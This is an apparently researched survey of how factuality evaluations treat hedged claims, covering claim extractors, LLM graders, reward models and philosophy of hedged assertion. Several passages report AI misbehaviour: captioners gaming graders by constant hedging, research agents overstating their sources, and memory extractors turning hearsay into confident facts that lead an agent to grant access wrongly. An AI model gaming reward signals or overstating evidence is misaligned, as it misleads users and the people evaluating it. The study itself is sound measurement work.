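| Claim discarded | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Hedge kept, "possibly X" accepted as true | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hedge kept, "possibly X" found unsupported | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Precision ranges from 0.50 to 0.90 for the same text. That range is wider than many gaps between models, so changing the extractor alone could reverse the ranking of two systems that hedge at different rates.

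Discarding the hedged claims raises precision from 0.70 to 0.83 because they are less accurate than the unhedged ones. If both groups were equally accurate, precision would stay the same. Discarding hedged claims therefore benefits a model that hedges the claims it is most likely to get wrong. Accepting "possibly X" as true is far more lenient, since a model that hedged all ten claims would get a precision of 1.00.

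The effect on F1@K depends on how many supported claims the answer already has. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (C + K).

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score if its probability of being true is more than half the current score, as with a guess under SimpleQA's F-score. The hedged claims in the example are true half the time, well above that threshold, so discarding them at K = 10 lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.63.

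Once S reaches K, recall is at its maximum and only precision can change the score. At K = 5, discarding the same four claims raises the score from 0.82 to 0.91. An extractor that discards hedged claims therefore rewards selective hedging in long answers and penalizes it in short ones. If it discards hedged claims from every model's answers, the median falls and K can fall with it, which makes full recall easier for models that rarely hedge.

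### How often extraction loses hedges

Checks of extraction quality have mostly looked for errors other than lost hedges. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. They judged 409 faithful to the answers and found that the model had missed only three claims. This is reassuring about names and dates, but they had no separate criterion for hedges. A reviewer looking for factual errors could easily accept "debuted on KING-TV" as a faithful version of "possibly debuted on KING-TV".

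Song and colleagues trained a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to imitate GPT-4's claim extractions. The two models' outputs matched exactly in 44% of cases. One recurring difference was that Mistral omitted short words and made the claim less specific, for example by shortening "summarily laying off workers" to "laying off workers". Hedges are often single words and could disappear in the same way, although Mistral kept "can" in that example.

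An automatic check might catch such losses. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes a correctness score equal to the share of extracted claims that the original text entails. "Possibly debuted on KING-TV" does not entail "debuted on KING-TV", so in theory the score falls when a hedge is dropped. But Huang trained the scoring model on Wikipedia summaries, which seldom express personal doubt. The incorrect examples paired a text with claims from a different part of the same summary, not with its own claims stripped of a hedge. The model's 99% accuracy on similar test data is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a missing "possibly".

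The closest measurements come from research on AI agent memory. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short, standalone facts that an agent can consult later, which is much like claim extraction. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave mem0 five messages announcing that a fictional employee, Alice, had become an administrator. Across four extraction models, four or five of the five stored facts had no marker of uncertainty. Kwon calls these facts "de-hedged".

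That label is misleading because the messages contained no explicit hedges, such as "probably", for an extractor to delete. A typical message was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The rate measures how often a casual remark like this is stored as a flat statement of fact. Kwon also reports a "laundering rate" for lost attribution, which is the share of stored facts that omit who made the claim. It was 100% for both mem0 and LangMem.

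Kwon ran a cleaner test on a third product, Zep, with explicit hedges about twelve different people:

| Input | Flat fact stored |
|---|---|
| "Probably an admin" | 0 of 12 |
| "Rumor has it" that the person was promoted | 11 of 12 |
| A claim attributed to someone | 12 of 12 |

Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it almost always turned hearsay into one. One product and twelve people are too few to estimate general rates. If claim extractors behave similarly, though, they will often drop words such as "reportedly", and the verifier will check whether the series debuted on KING-TV when the answer said only that there were reports that it did.

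Qualifications can also disappear before evaluation begins, when a model summarizes its sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with the documents the reports cited. A judge model scored each conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, with 3 or more indicating material overstatement. Between 85% and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more, depending on the dataset. The lowest share for any system on any dataset was about 23%.

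These shares are approximate, since one human annotator gave the same score as the judge on 56% of 73 conclusions and agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The measure also covers more than hedges, because a conclusion can overstate the evidence by applying a narrow result too widely. A 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, which Singha Roy and colleagues cite, also measured more than hedging. It covered about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that language models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to overgeneralize. A claim extractor is also a language model that condenses text, so it may well have the same tendency, but neither study tested extractors.

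### Prompts that preserve the wording

Some newer extraction prompts require claims to keep the answer's own words. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it is implausible, so that it does not silently correct mistakes. In Huang's example, an answer gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty, and if the extractor substitutes the right one, the error counts as a success. The copying instruction does not mention hedges, but an extractor that follows it will keep them.

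The claim, including its hedge, then goes to a small entailment model, which estimates the probability that each passage of a source document supports or contradicts it. A claim's score is its highest support probability minus its highest contradiction probability. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer as hallucinated. Otherwise, it flags the answer if the geometric mean of the scores is 0.5 or less.

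A single hedge can therefore change the verdict on the whole answer. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 each and the tenth is "possibly debuted on KING-TV". If the hedge softens the apparent contradiction just enough for that claim to score 0.02, the answer gets about 0.39 and passes, but if the claim scores −0.02, the answer gets 1 and fails. Copying the hedge keeps the claim faithful to the text, but the verdict then depends on how the entailment model interprets "possibly".

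Singha Roy and colleagues require their extractor to copy each conclusion with all its hedges and qualifications, and to skip the conclusion if it cannot include them coherently. However, the extractor removes attributions such as "studies show", so a conclusion that depended on its attribution would still be stated more categorically.

They also specify how to weigh a hedge against evidence. If a report calls a method "usually best", evidence of frequent losses counts against the claim, but evidence of occasional losses does not. This makes the hedged claim refutable, because "usually" implies a rough frequency. The approach is less useful for "possibly debuted on KING-TV", because "possibly" describes the writer's confidence about a one-time event, not a frequency.

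Keeping hedges in the extracted claims lets the score reflect improvements in hedging. Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models the full text of the documents their reports had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of conclusions with material overstatement fell from 29% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The main conclusions often stayed the same but were worded less decisively and included more of the necessary limitations. An extractor that dropped hedges would have hidden much of this improvement.

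Kwon tested a similar change to memory extraction. The default prompt specifies "short standalone statements", and the revised one adds an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. An agent then used the stored facts to decide who could access restricted files and other resources. When the facts came from hedged hearsay, the revised prompt reduced wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%. Facts from confident statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them. The percentages measure the agent's decisions, not how many hedges survived, and Kwon notes that the extractor still dropped some hedges.

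Another option is to extract the bare claim and record its hedge separately. Hedged claims could then be scored on their own, as they are in the training method LoGU. The verifier would check "debuted on KING-TV", a claim that evidence can refute, and the scoring rule would set how much the hedge counts. The ten-claim answer would have two results, 5 of 6 for flat claims and 2 of 4 for hedged ones, instead of a single precision figure that depends on the extractor. This works for "I think" and "possibly" when they express the writer's doubt. But in "the drug may reduce the risk of stroke", "may" is part of what the evidence must support, so the extractor would have to leave it in the claim.

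## How automatic graders and reward models treat hedged wording

SimpleQA's grading prompt includes an instruction to ignore hedges, but the grader is a language model, and wording that should be irrelevant can still affect its verdicts. Researchers test for this by giving a grader the same answer with and without a hedge and comparing the verdicts.

### PolyJudge-Uncertain

The most tightly controlled of these tests is PolyJudge-Uncertain, which Datta and Baitalik (2026) introduced in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*. It contains 320 short factual questions, each with a right answer and a deliberately wrong one. Every answer appears in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), both unhedged and opening with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". This gives 5,120 items (320 questions × 2 answers × 4 language settings × 2 wordings). The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini,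 received the question, the reference answer and one candidate answer, and marked the candidate as correct or incorrect.

A pilot with 80 items from five questions seemed to show a large penalty for hedging. The grader accepted 19 of 20 correct answers when they were stated without hedging, but only 12 of 20 when they were hedged. Datta and Baitalik read the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the grader to misread. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added checks for faults such as mislabelled items and wrong answers that contained the right one.

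The penalty disappeared in the full study. The grader accepted 99.84% of correct unhedged answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in total, seven of them on a question whose supposedly wrong answer, "Luna", is another name for the Moon. The pilot had only five questions, far fewer than the full study, so one or two awkward ones could have produced much of the gap, and the bad Hindi may not explain all of it.

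Datta and Baitalik then showed the grader two answers at once, in random order, and asked it to pick the more correct one or call a tie.

| The two answers | Flat answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one right, flat one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The paper calls confidence a tie-breaker because the grader almost never chose a wrong answer for sounding more confident, but nearly always chose the unhedged answer when both were right. The grader could call a tie, and did so for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong.

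The result comes from one grader and one prompt, and Datta and Baitalik have not yet compared the grader's verdicts with human ones. They also note that a short, unhedged answer looks more like the reference answer, which could explain part of the grader's preference for it. A grader of long explanations might behave differently.

### Earlier results from EMBER

The pilot's result had seemed plausible because an earlier study had found large penalties. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced EMBER, which tests how graders react to "epistemic markers". These include hedges and strengtherners such as "certainly", which make a claim sound more certain than a plain statement would. One part of EMBER has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Newbing gave to trivia and search questions, with a human verdict on each. The other has 823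 pairs of right and wrong responses to instructions. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to add common markers and had people check the results.

The table shows how often five graders accepted GPT-4's right answers, and how often they chose the right response from a pair.

| Grader | Accepts right answer, flat | Accepts right answer, hedged | Chooses right response, both flat | Chooses right response, only it hedged |
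|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

When the models graded single answers, hedging lowered the scores given by GPT-4o by 19 points and those given by Llama-3-8B by 47, but slightly raised those given by GPT-4-turbo. When comparing two responses, all five graders chose the correct one less often if it was the only one with a hedge. Strengtheners also tended to lower scores, but by less, so most of these graders gave higher scores to answers with neither kind of marker.

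Hedging barely changed human graders' accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave people 100 of the answers in each style, along with the references. The graders were 87.3% accurate on flat answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

Differences in hedge wording may explain why EMBER found a penalty for single answers and PolyJudge-Uncertain did not. EMBER's hedges include "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could easily mistake for an abstention. "I think" and "probably" are much less likely to be misread that way. The graders also differ, so comparing the two studies does not show which kind of hedge causes the penalty.

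Newer graders mostly choose the right answer even when the wording favors the wrong one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, rewrote 500 pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions so that the right one was hedged and the wrong one emphatic ("It is definitively established that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Adding a warning about confident wording to the prompt raised the last two to about 96%, as did asking the grader to critique its first verdict. There is no baseline in which neither answer is hedged or emphatic, so the graders may have made some of these errors regardless of wording.

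Hongli Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared graders' verdicts before and after responses were reworded. They started with pairs of responses that people had already ranked, then made the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive. Another model checked that the better response was still better, which left 351 pairs. The share of a grader's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Four models trained specifically as graders did worse on the whole, with rates from 26.3% to 68.4%, so specialized training does not guarantee that a grader will ignore how assertively a response is worded.

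### Why a small preference matters more in a comparison

When a grader marks one answer against a reference, most answers are clearly right or clearly wrong, so a slight bias against hedges changes the verdict only in borderline cases. The same bias matters more when a grader compares two answers, because the verdict depends on the difference between them. If the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bias decides every comparison in favor of the unhedged one.

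Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 70, only A is right on 12, only B is right on 8, and both are wrong on 10. A hedges every answer and B never does. If a strict grader marks each answer separately, A wins by 82 to 78. If the grader instead compares the two answers to each question and behaves as GPT-4o-mini did in PolyJudge-Uncertain, A wins about 12 comparisons and B about 79, mainly because B wins every comparison in which both answers are right. The ranking therefore depends more on style when both models are right more often.

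Lee and colleagues found that adding hedges can reverse a grader's preference. With Llama-3-70B as the grader, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. When they added hedges to GPT-4o's responses without changing the content, that share fell to 22.8%.

Under strict grading, a fair comparison prompt would tell the grader to call a tie when two answers differ only in their hedges. If the rule rewards well-placed hedges, the grader also needs the probability that each claim was right, which the two texts don't provide.

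### Reward models

Reward models apply the same kind of comparison during training. A reward model is a language model that gives a response a single number, and developers use that number to train another model by reinforcement learning. They usually fit the reward model to human choices between two responses, by minimizing

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Only the difference matters. Any feature that is more common in the chosen responses can therefore earn a higher score, whether or not it was the reason for the choice.

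*Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined several public datasets of human preferences between responses and found hedges in slightly fewer chosen responses (4.47%) than rejected ones (5.02%). Strengtheners, or expressions of certainty, were also a little more common in rejected responses, so the annotators seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked certainty. The comparison does not control for accuracy, so some hedged responses may have been rejected because they were worse.

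The same study tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on such data. The model gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges. But the responses contained only these opening phrases and no answer, so the scores don't show how much the wording would matter relative to correctness.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a complete response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the response itself. Models trained with human feedback also reported confidence mostly near the top of the scale, while their earlier versions used more of the scale.

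The most direct evidence on hedged answers comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models on four sets of questions, comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". In their view, a reward model that is competent at a task should score the four possible cases in this order:

flat and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ flat and wrong.

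The order allows equal scores, so strict grading satisfies it, but the reward models did not. On average, they chose the right answer over an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they preferred the unhedged wrong answer to the hedged right one more than half the time. Most also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard, chose the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

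Such a preference can cancel out a fair scoring rule if developers train on both. Suppose the rule gives a wrong answer 0.5 points more if it is hedged and a right answer 0.25 points less. For an answer with probability p of being right, hedging changes the expected score by

0.5(1 − p) − 0.25p = 0.5 − 0.75p,

so the model should hedge whenever p is below 67%. If a reward model then takes 0.3 points off every hedged answer, hedging pays only when p is below 27%. A deduction of 0.5 points or more means that it never pays. The test still has a sensible rule, but the model has learned to answer flatly.

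*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, deliberately penalizes hedges beyond about one per 90 words, with each extra hedge reducing the reward by about 10%. The penalty is meant to stop captioners from gaming the grader by hedging constantly. Ordinary reward models have no such allowance and can penalize even a single well-placed "I'm not sure".

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training reward models further on matched copies, so that the models favored high confidence for chosen responses and low confidence for rejected ones. On grade-school math problems, this lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The method treats human preference as a stand-in for correctness, so wherever people had chosen a false answer, it would train the reward model to favor high confidence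 in that answer.

Fein and colleagues adjust the reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activations for hedged answers, subtract the average for flat ones, and remove the resulting "hedging direction" from the activations before the model computes a score. The average penalty for hedging a right answer then fell to nearly zero or slightly below for all five models, with no loss of average accuracy on a general test of reward models. The models still preferred flat wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and mostly preferred hedged wording where they ranked them incorrectly.

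*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one bias can strengthen another. Hedging makes an answer longer, so a correction that rewards hedges could also reward padding.

### Validating a grader on hedged answers

A grader's overall agreement with human graders is weak evidence of how it treats hedges. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a Qwen grader using a version of SimpleQA's prompt agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, but on only 86.7% of 60 replies where it and a simple rule-based grader disagreed. Those 60 were not selected for hedging, but the gap shows that a grader can be less reliable on difficult replies than on a random sample.

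A direct test of how a grader treats hedging needs pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, including both correct and incorrect answers. Adding the hedge should change no verdicts under strict grading, and under a partial-credit rule it should change each score by the amount the rule specifies.

Testers should keep results for right and wrong answers separate, because the effects of hedging can offset each other. In EMBER, hedging GPT-4's answers lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a grader by 47.2 points on right answers and raised it by 40.4 points on wrong ones, because it rejected more of both. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy would have fallen by only 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues therefore also report a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change in either direction when they add a marker. Some verdicts would switch without any hedge, so testers should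 also grade the same text repeatedly to measure the grader's ordinary inconsistency, much as Haas and colleagues did to find unclear replies.

The matched answers also need checking, because the pilot for PolyJudge-Uncertain shows that low scores for clumsy sentences can be mistaken for a bias against hedging. Length can cause similar confusion, since "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds several words. A third version with a neutral phrase of the same length would show whether the doubt or the extra words affected the score. When a grader compares two answers, testers should present each pair in both orders and include pairs whose correct verdict is a tie.

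A grader that gives partial credit must also judge how strong a hedge is, which requires human labels, and people do not automatically agree on these. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters sorted replies into "hedged", "qualified" and "assertive". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.498 at first, but rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the replies again. Clear definitions helped the raters agree, but the labels still could not teach a grader to tell a flat claim from a mildly hedged one, because "qualified" covered both "likely" and plain statements with no hedge.

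Disagreement between human raters also limits how closely an automatic grader can match them. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that graders matched human scores less well on responses to instructions where the raters disagreed. It recommends a clear rubric as the main way to reduce this disagreement. For hedges, the rubric would need examples at each strength, such as "probably" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and several people should label each example before anyone compares the grader's labels with theirs.

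## Is a hedged false claim an error?

Graders and claim extractors treat "I think it debuted on KING-TV, but I'm not sure" in incompatible ways, sometimes without anyone having chosen the treatment. The arguments for choosing one treatment over another fall into four positions:

- On the strict position, the station is wrong, so the claim is an error however the speaker hedged it.
- On the confident-error position, only a falsehood stated without suitable qualification is a hallucination, the usual name for a language model's false statements.
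- On the abstention position, a hedged answer belongs with "I don't know", because both warn the reader that the model may not have the answer.
- On the changed-content position, the speaker claimed only that KING-TV was likely or possible, so that is what the scorer should check.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "error", which can mean that a claim is false or that the speaker was wrong to make it. If someone makes a reasonable guess and says "I think it's in the drawer", they have done nothing wrong even if the drawer is empty. A speaker can also be wrong to state a guess as fact when the guess happens to be true.

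### The strict position

Strict grading counts a hedged false claim as an error, partly because a hedge describes the speaker's confidence, which has no bearing on facts such as which station a series debuted on. False claims also often lose their hedges when repeated. Readers repeat them from memory, and Kwon's tests of agent memory showed that software can store hearsay as unqualified fact. Finally, a model can easily add a hedge to any claim, so a rule that excuses hedged errors is easy to exploit.

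NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* applies the strict position to news. Analysts test each chatbot on ten false claims already spreading online, and put each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. They label each of the 30 replies as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. The misinformation label covers replies that repeat the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Counting replies with caveats as misinformation makes sense for claims that fact-checkers have already disproved, since a malicious user can delete the caveat. It is less compelling for an obscure question about a television station, where a guess might help and nobody is running a disinformation campaign.

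The obvious objection to strict grading is that it gives an honest wrong guess the same mark as an unhedged falsehood. A defender can reply that truth and candor need separate marks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores chatbots separately on factuality and on transparency, which includes whether they communicate uncertainty. The hedged mention of KING-TV would fail on factuality but could still earn credit for transparency. This answers the objection only if people look at both scores.

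Another objection is that whoever drops the hedge is to blame for the resulting falsehood. In *Hedged testimony*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk describes a hearer who is told that something is possible and repeats it to a third person as fact. If the third person asks how the hearer knows, the hearer cannot pass the question back to the original speaker, who never claimed to know. That seems right about blame, but the falsehood spreads anyway. A scorer measuring how much false material a model releases can therefore accept this point and still grade strictly.

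### Hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues (2026) define hallucinations as confident errors, meaning incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. They call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

Yona and colleagues start from current models' limited discrimination, meaning their limited ability to tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a model has 100 answers in which it is 60% confident, and 60 of them are right. If every error counts as a hallucination, the model can avoid the 40 errors only by withholding all 100 answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%. With discrimination at the top of the range found in published studies, it still had to withhold about 28%. Hedging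 avoids this loss because the reader gets every answer along with a warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor, who does not know everything but can tell a firm diagnosis from a working hypothesis.

The argument depends on the word "appropriate". Yona and colleagues require faithful uncertainty, so a hedge excuses an error only if it reflects the model's own doubt about that answer. Adding "I think" to every sentence therefore doesn't excuse a model's errors. But this requirement also means that nobody can identify a hallucination from the text alone. The same sentence about KING-TV would be a fair hypothesis if the model was unsure of it, but a hallucination if the model was sure.

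Critics can object that the definition lowers the hallucination rate without making any answer truer. If a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and learns to hedge exactly those 40, its hallucination rate falls from 40% to zero while its accuracy stays at 60%. Yona and colleagues reply that models still need to learn more facts, since only more knowledge can remove "honest mistakes", their term for the remaining errors, where a model is confident and wrong. The reply is fair, but it means that evaluations reporting a confident-error rate should always report accuracy too.

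A hedge in a long reply can apply to a single date or line of code, with the rest stated without qualification. This also addresses the objection that users prefer decisive answers.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal et al., 2026) examined 91 papers on text models that had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 of them (35%) defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 counted any factual error as a hallucination, 19 counted output unfaithful to a source document, and 4 counted output that contradicts itself.

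Even the 32 papers often ignored the distinction in practice. By Kim and colleagues' classification, only 15 acknowledged it, while ten treated all wrong outputs alike and seven used signs of uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them the hypothesis. Twenty-three said that research should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and "uncertainty" here included both doubt stated in a model's output and doubt that researchers estimate by other means. A respondent could therefore want the distinction and still mark "I think it was KING-TV" as an error.

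### Grouping hedged answers with "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues combine the confident-error definition with the abstention position. They classify both "I don't know" and low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe..." as expressed uncertainty, because either reply shows that the model may be wrong, while a confident error gives the reader no cue to check.

Both replies have that cue, but only the hedged answer names a station that a reader could look up or act on. Grouping them together therefore suits a researcher who wants to isolate unflagged errors, but not one who wants to measure how much information, true or false, a model gives.

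To apply their categories, Kim and colleagues ask each question many times. They vary the phrasing, the instructions and the settings that control randomness, without adding hints. They then label the question as a whole:

1. If the reply to the original prompt is right, there is no error to classify.
2. If that reply is not right but any variant produces the right answer, the question is a "semantic illusion". The model can reach the fact but does so inconsistently.
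3. If no variant produces the right answer and at least one reply expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every reply is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the question is a "confabulation".

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

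The rule has a serious weakness, because one expression of doubt anywhere in the test can change the label of the whole question. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions, using three instructions that asked only for an answer and a fourth that added "If uncertain, say: I don't know".

| Instructions tested | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
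|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The fourth instruction nearly eliminated confabulations, though the models could have answered under the first three exactly as before. Suppose a model answers "KING-TV" without hedging to every ordinary version of the question, but writes "I don't know" once when the prompt invites it to. The question no longer counts as a hallucination, even though anyone who asked it in the ordinary way would have received an unhedged false answer. That one admission could occur in any of 600 conditions, given 30 paraphrases, four instructions and five randomness settings.

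The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting an abstention as a hallucination. As formally written, step 2 applies whenever the original reply is not right, which includes "I don't know." If a model abstains on the original question but later answers "KVOS-TV" to a paraphrase, the question counts as a semantic illusion and therefore as a hallucination, although the model's first reply contained no false claim.

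The technical definition counts a reply as uncertain only if the model refuses or reports zero confidence, so "about 60% sure" would count as a commitment. The extra instruction also invited only abstention. The 32% in the table therefore mainly reflects abstentions and provides little evidence about hedged answers.

This affects one of the study's main findings. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly detect doubt the model has already expressed. But that comparison used the first labelling, in which expressed uncertainty made up about 2% of errors. The order was similar under the second labelling, but the detectors used only the original prompt, and the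 model may have expressed the doubt behind the label only in response to a different instruction.

Labelling each reply separately would avoid most of these problems. A tester could report how often the model states a falsehood without hedging in reply to an ordinary question, and how often it admits doubt when invited to. Kim and colleagues call their labels diagnostics that depend on the conditions tested. A label for the whole question can still help diagnose why a model fails, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular hedged answer was an error.

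### What a hedged speaker asserts

The changed-content position has one attractive premise, which is that a scorer should check what the speaker actually claimed. Philosophers and linguists have studied whether a hedge changes the claim since long before language models existed.

"Possibly" is the simplest case. On a standard account, which van Elswyk takes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, "possibly X" is true if X holds in at least one of the ways the world might be, given a body of evidence. If you have searched the house for your keys but not the car, "possibly they're in the car" is true given what you know. Finding the keys later in a coat pocket does not make it a false report of the evidence you had. "Probably" is similar but stronger. On one account that van Elswyk discusses, a speaker who says "probably X" tells the hearer to give X a probability above 50%. As with a rain forecast,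 a single outcome cannot refute this.

"I think X" involves two separate questions, whether the speaker believes X and whether X is true. Someone who mistakenly believes that the series debuted on KING-TV and says "I think it debuted on KING-TV" reports their belief accurately but names the wrong station.

Whether a hedged claim is about a probability or the event itself depends on the conversation. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) compares two exchanges with the same answer, "Jane probably left the party". If the question was "Who probably left the party?", a listener can dispute the probability by objecting, "That's false. It is highly improbable that Jane left the party." If the question was "Who left the party?", the natural objection is "That's false. Only Jack left the party." This disputes whether Jane left, and "probably" only shows how strongly the speaker is committed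 to the answer.

Questions in factuality tests are about what is true, not what was probable given the model's evidence. One SimpleQA question, for example, is about which station a series debuted on. A listener who knew the answer would reply to a hedged wrong answer with "No, it was KVOS-TV", and would not accept "But I only said I thought so" as showing that the answer was right. On this analysis, the hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing its content.

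The idea goes back at least to Urmson's *Parenthetical verbs* (1952), which argues that verbs such as "believe" and "guess", when used in passing, prepare the hearer to judge how reliable a statement is. Nes, in *Assertion, Belief, and 'I believe'-Guarded Affirmation*, gives the example of a traveler who asks the way to the station and hears "I believe it is down the first street on your left". The traveler wanted directions, and a report on the speaker's beliefs would be useless if the station were elsewhere.

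*Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, by the linguist Mandy Simons, gives better support for the changed-content position. In one example, a speaker who is asked who Louise was with last night replies, "I think that she was with Bill." Simons agrees that the speaker is offering Bill as the answer, but denies that the speaker has asserted it, because asserting something commits a speaker to it completely. The speaker asserts only that they think so. So someone can offer a false answer without asserting anything false.

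Under both analyses, the speaker put KING-TV forward as the answer, so a scorer can mark it wrong, but neither analysis supports treating the hedged answer as equivalent to a flat assertion. The analyses differ on whether a hedged answer should be called an "assertion", which a scorer doesn't have to settle.

On a widely held view, speakers should assert only what they know. Benton and van Elswyk support this with sentences that sound wrong, such as "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did." The hedged version, "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did," sounds fine. According to van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse*, a flat statement signals by default that the speaker knows, and a hedge overrides that signal. Some philosophers think the norm is weaker and that people may assert what they merely believe, which would make the gap between flat and hedged claims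 narrower.

Van Elswyk generalizes the rule into a "positional norm", under which speakers must be in the position their words signal. Someone who states X flatly must know it, someone who says "X, I think" need only think it, and someone who says "possibly X" needs only evidence that leaves X open. Van Elswyk argues that without hedges, someone with a good guess but no knowledge would have to either stay silent or mislead the hearer.

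Under this norm, a person may say "I think it debuted on KING-TV" if they do think so, although the station is wrong. Someone who is guessing but says flatly "It debuted on KVOS-TV" breaks the norm, even though the station is right. An accuracy score is meant to measure truth, so it marks the first answer wrong and the second right. It doesn't measure whether the speaker was justified in sounding as certain as they did.

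Benton and van Elswyk leave open whether hedged assertions are assertions at all or a separate kind of act, like guessing or conjecturing. Even if they are a separate kind of act, it would be a mistake to score hedged answers in a quiz as "no claim" and leave them out of the count, because a guess in a quiz is still an answer and people expect it to be marked.

Van Elswyk's norm can apply even to software that has no beliefs and takes no responsibility, because it requires only a signal and something for the signal to match. A reader takes "I think" from a chatbot to mean that the answer is less reliable than one without a hedge, and researchers can test whether hedged answers are in fact less reliable.

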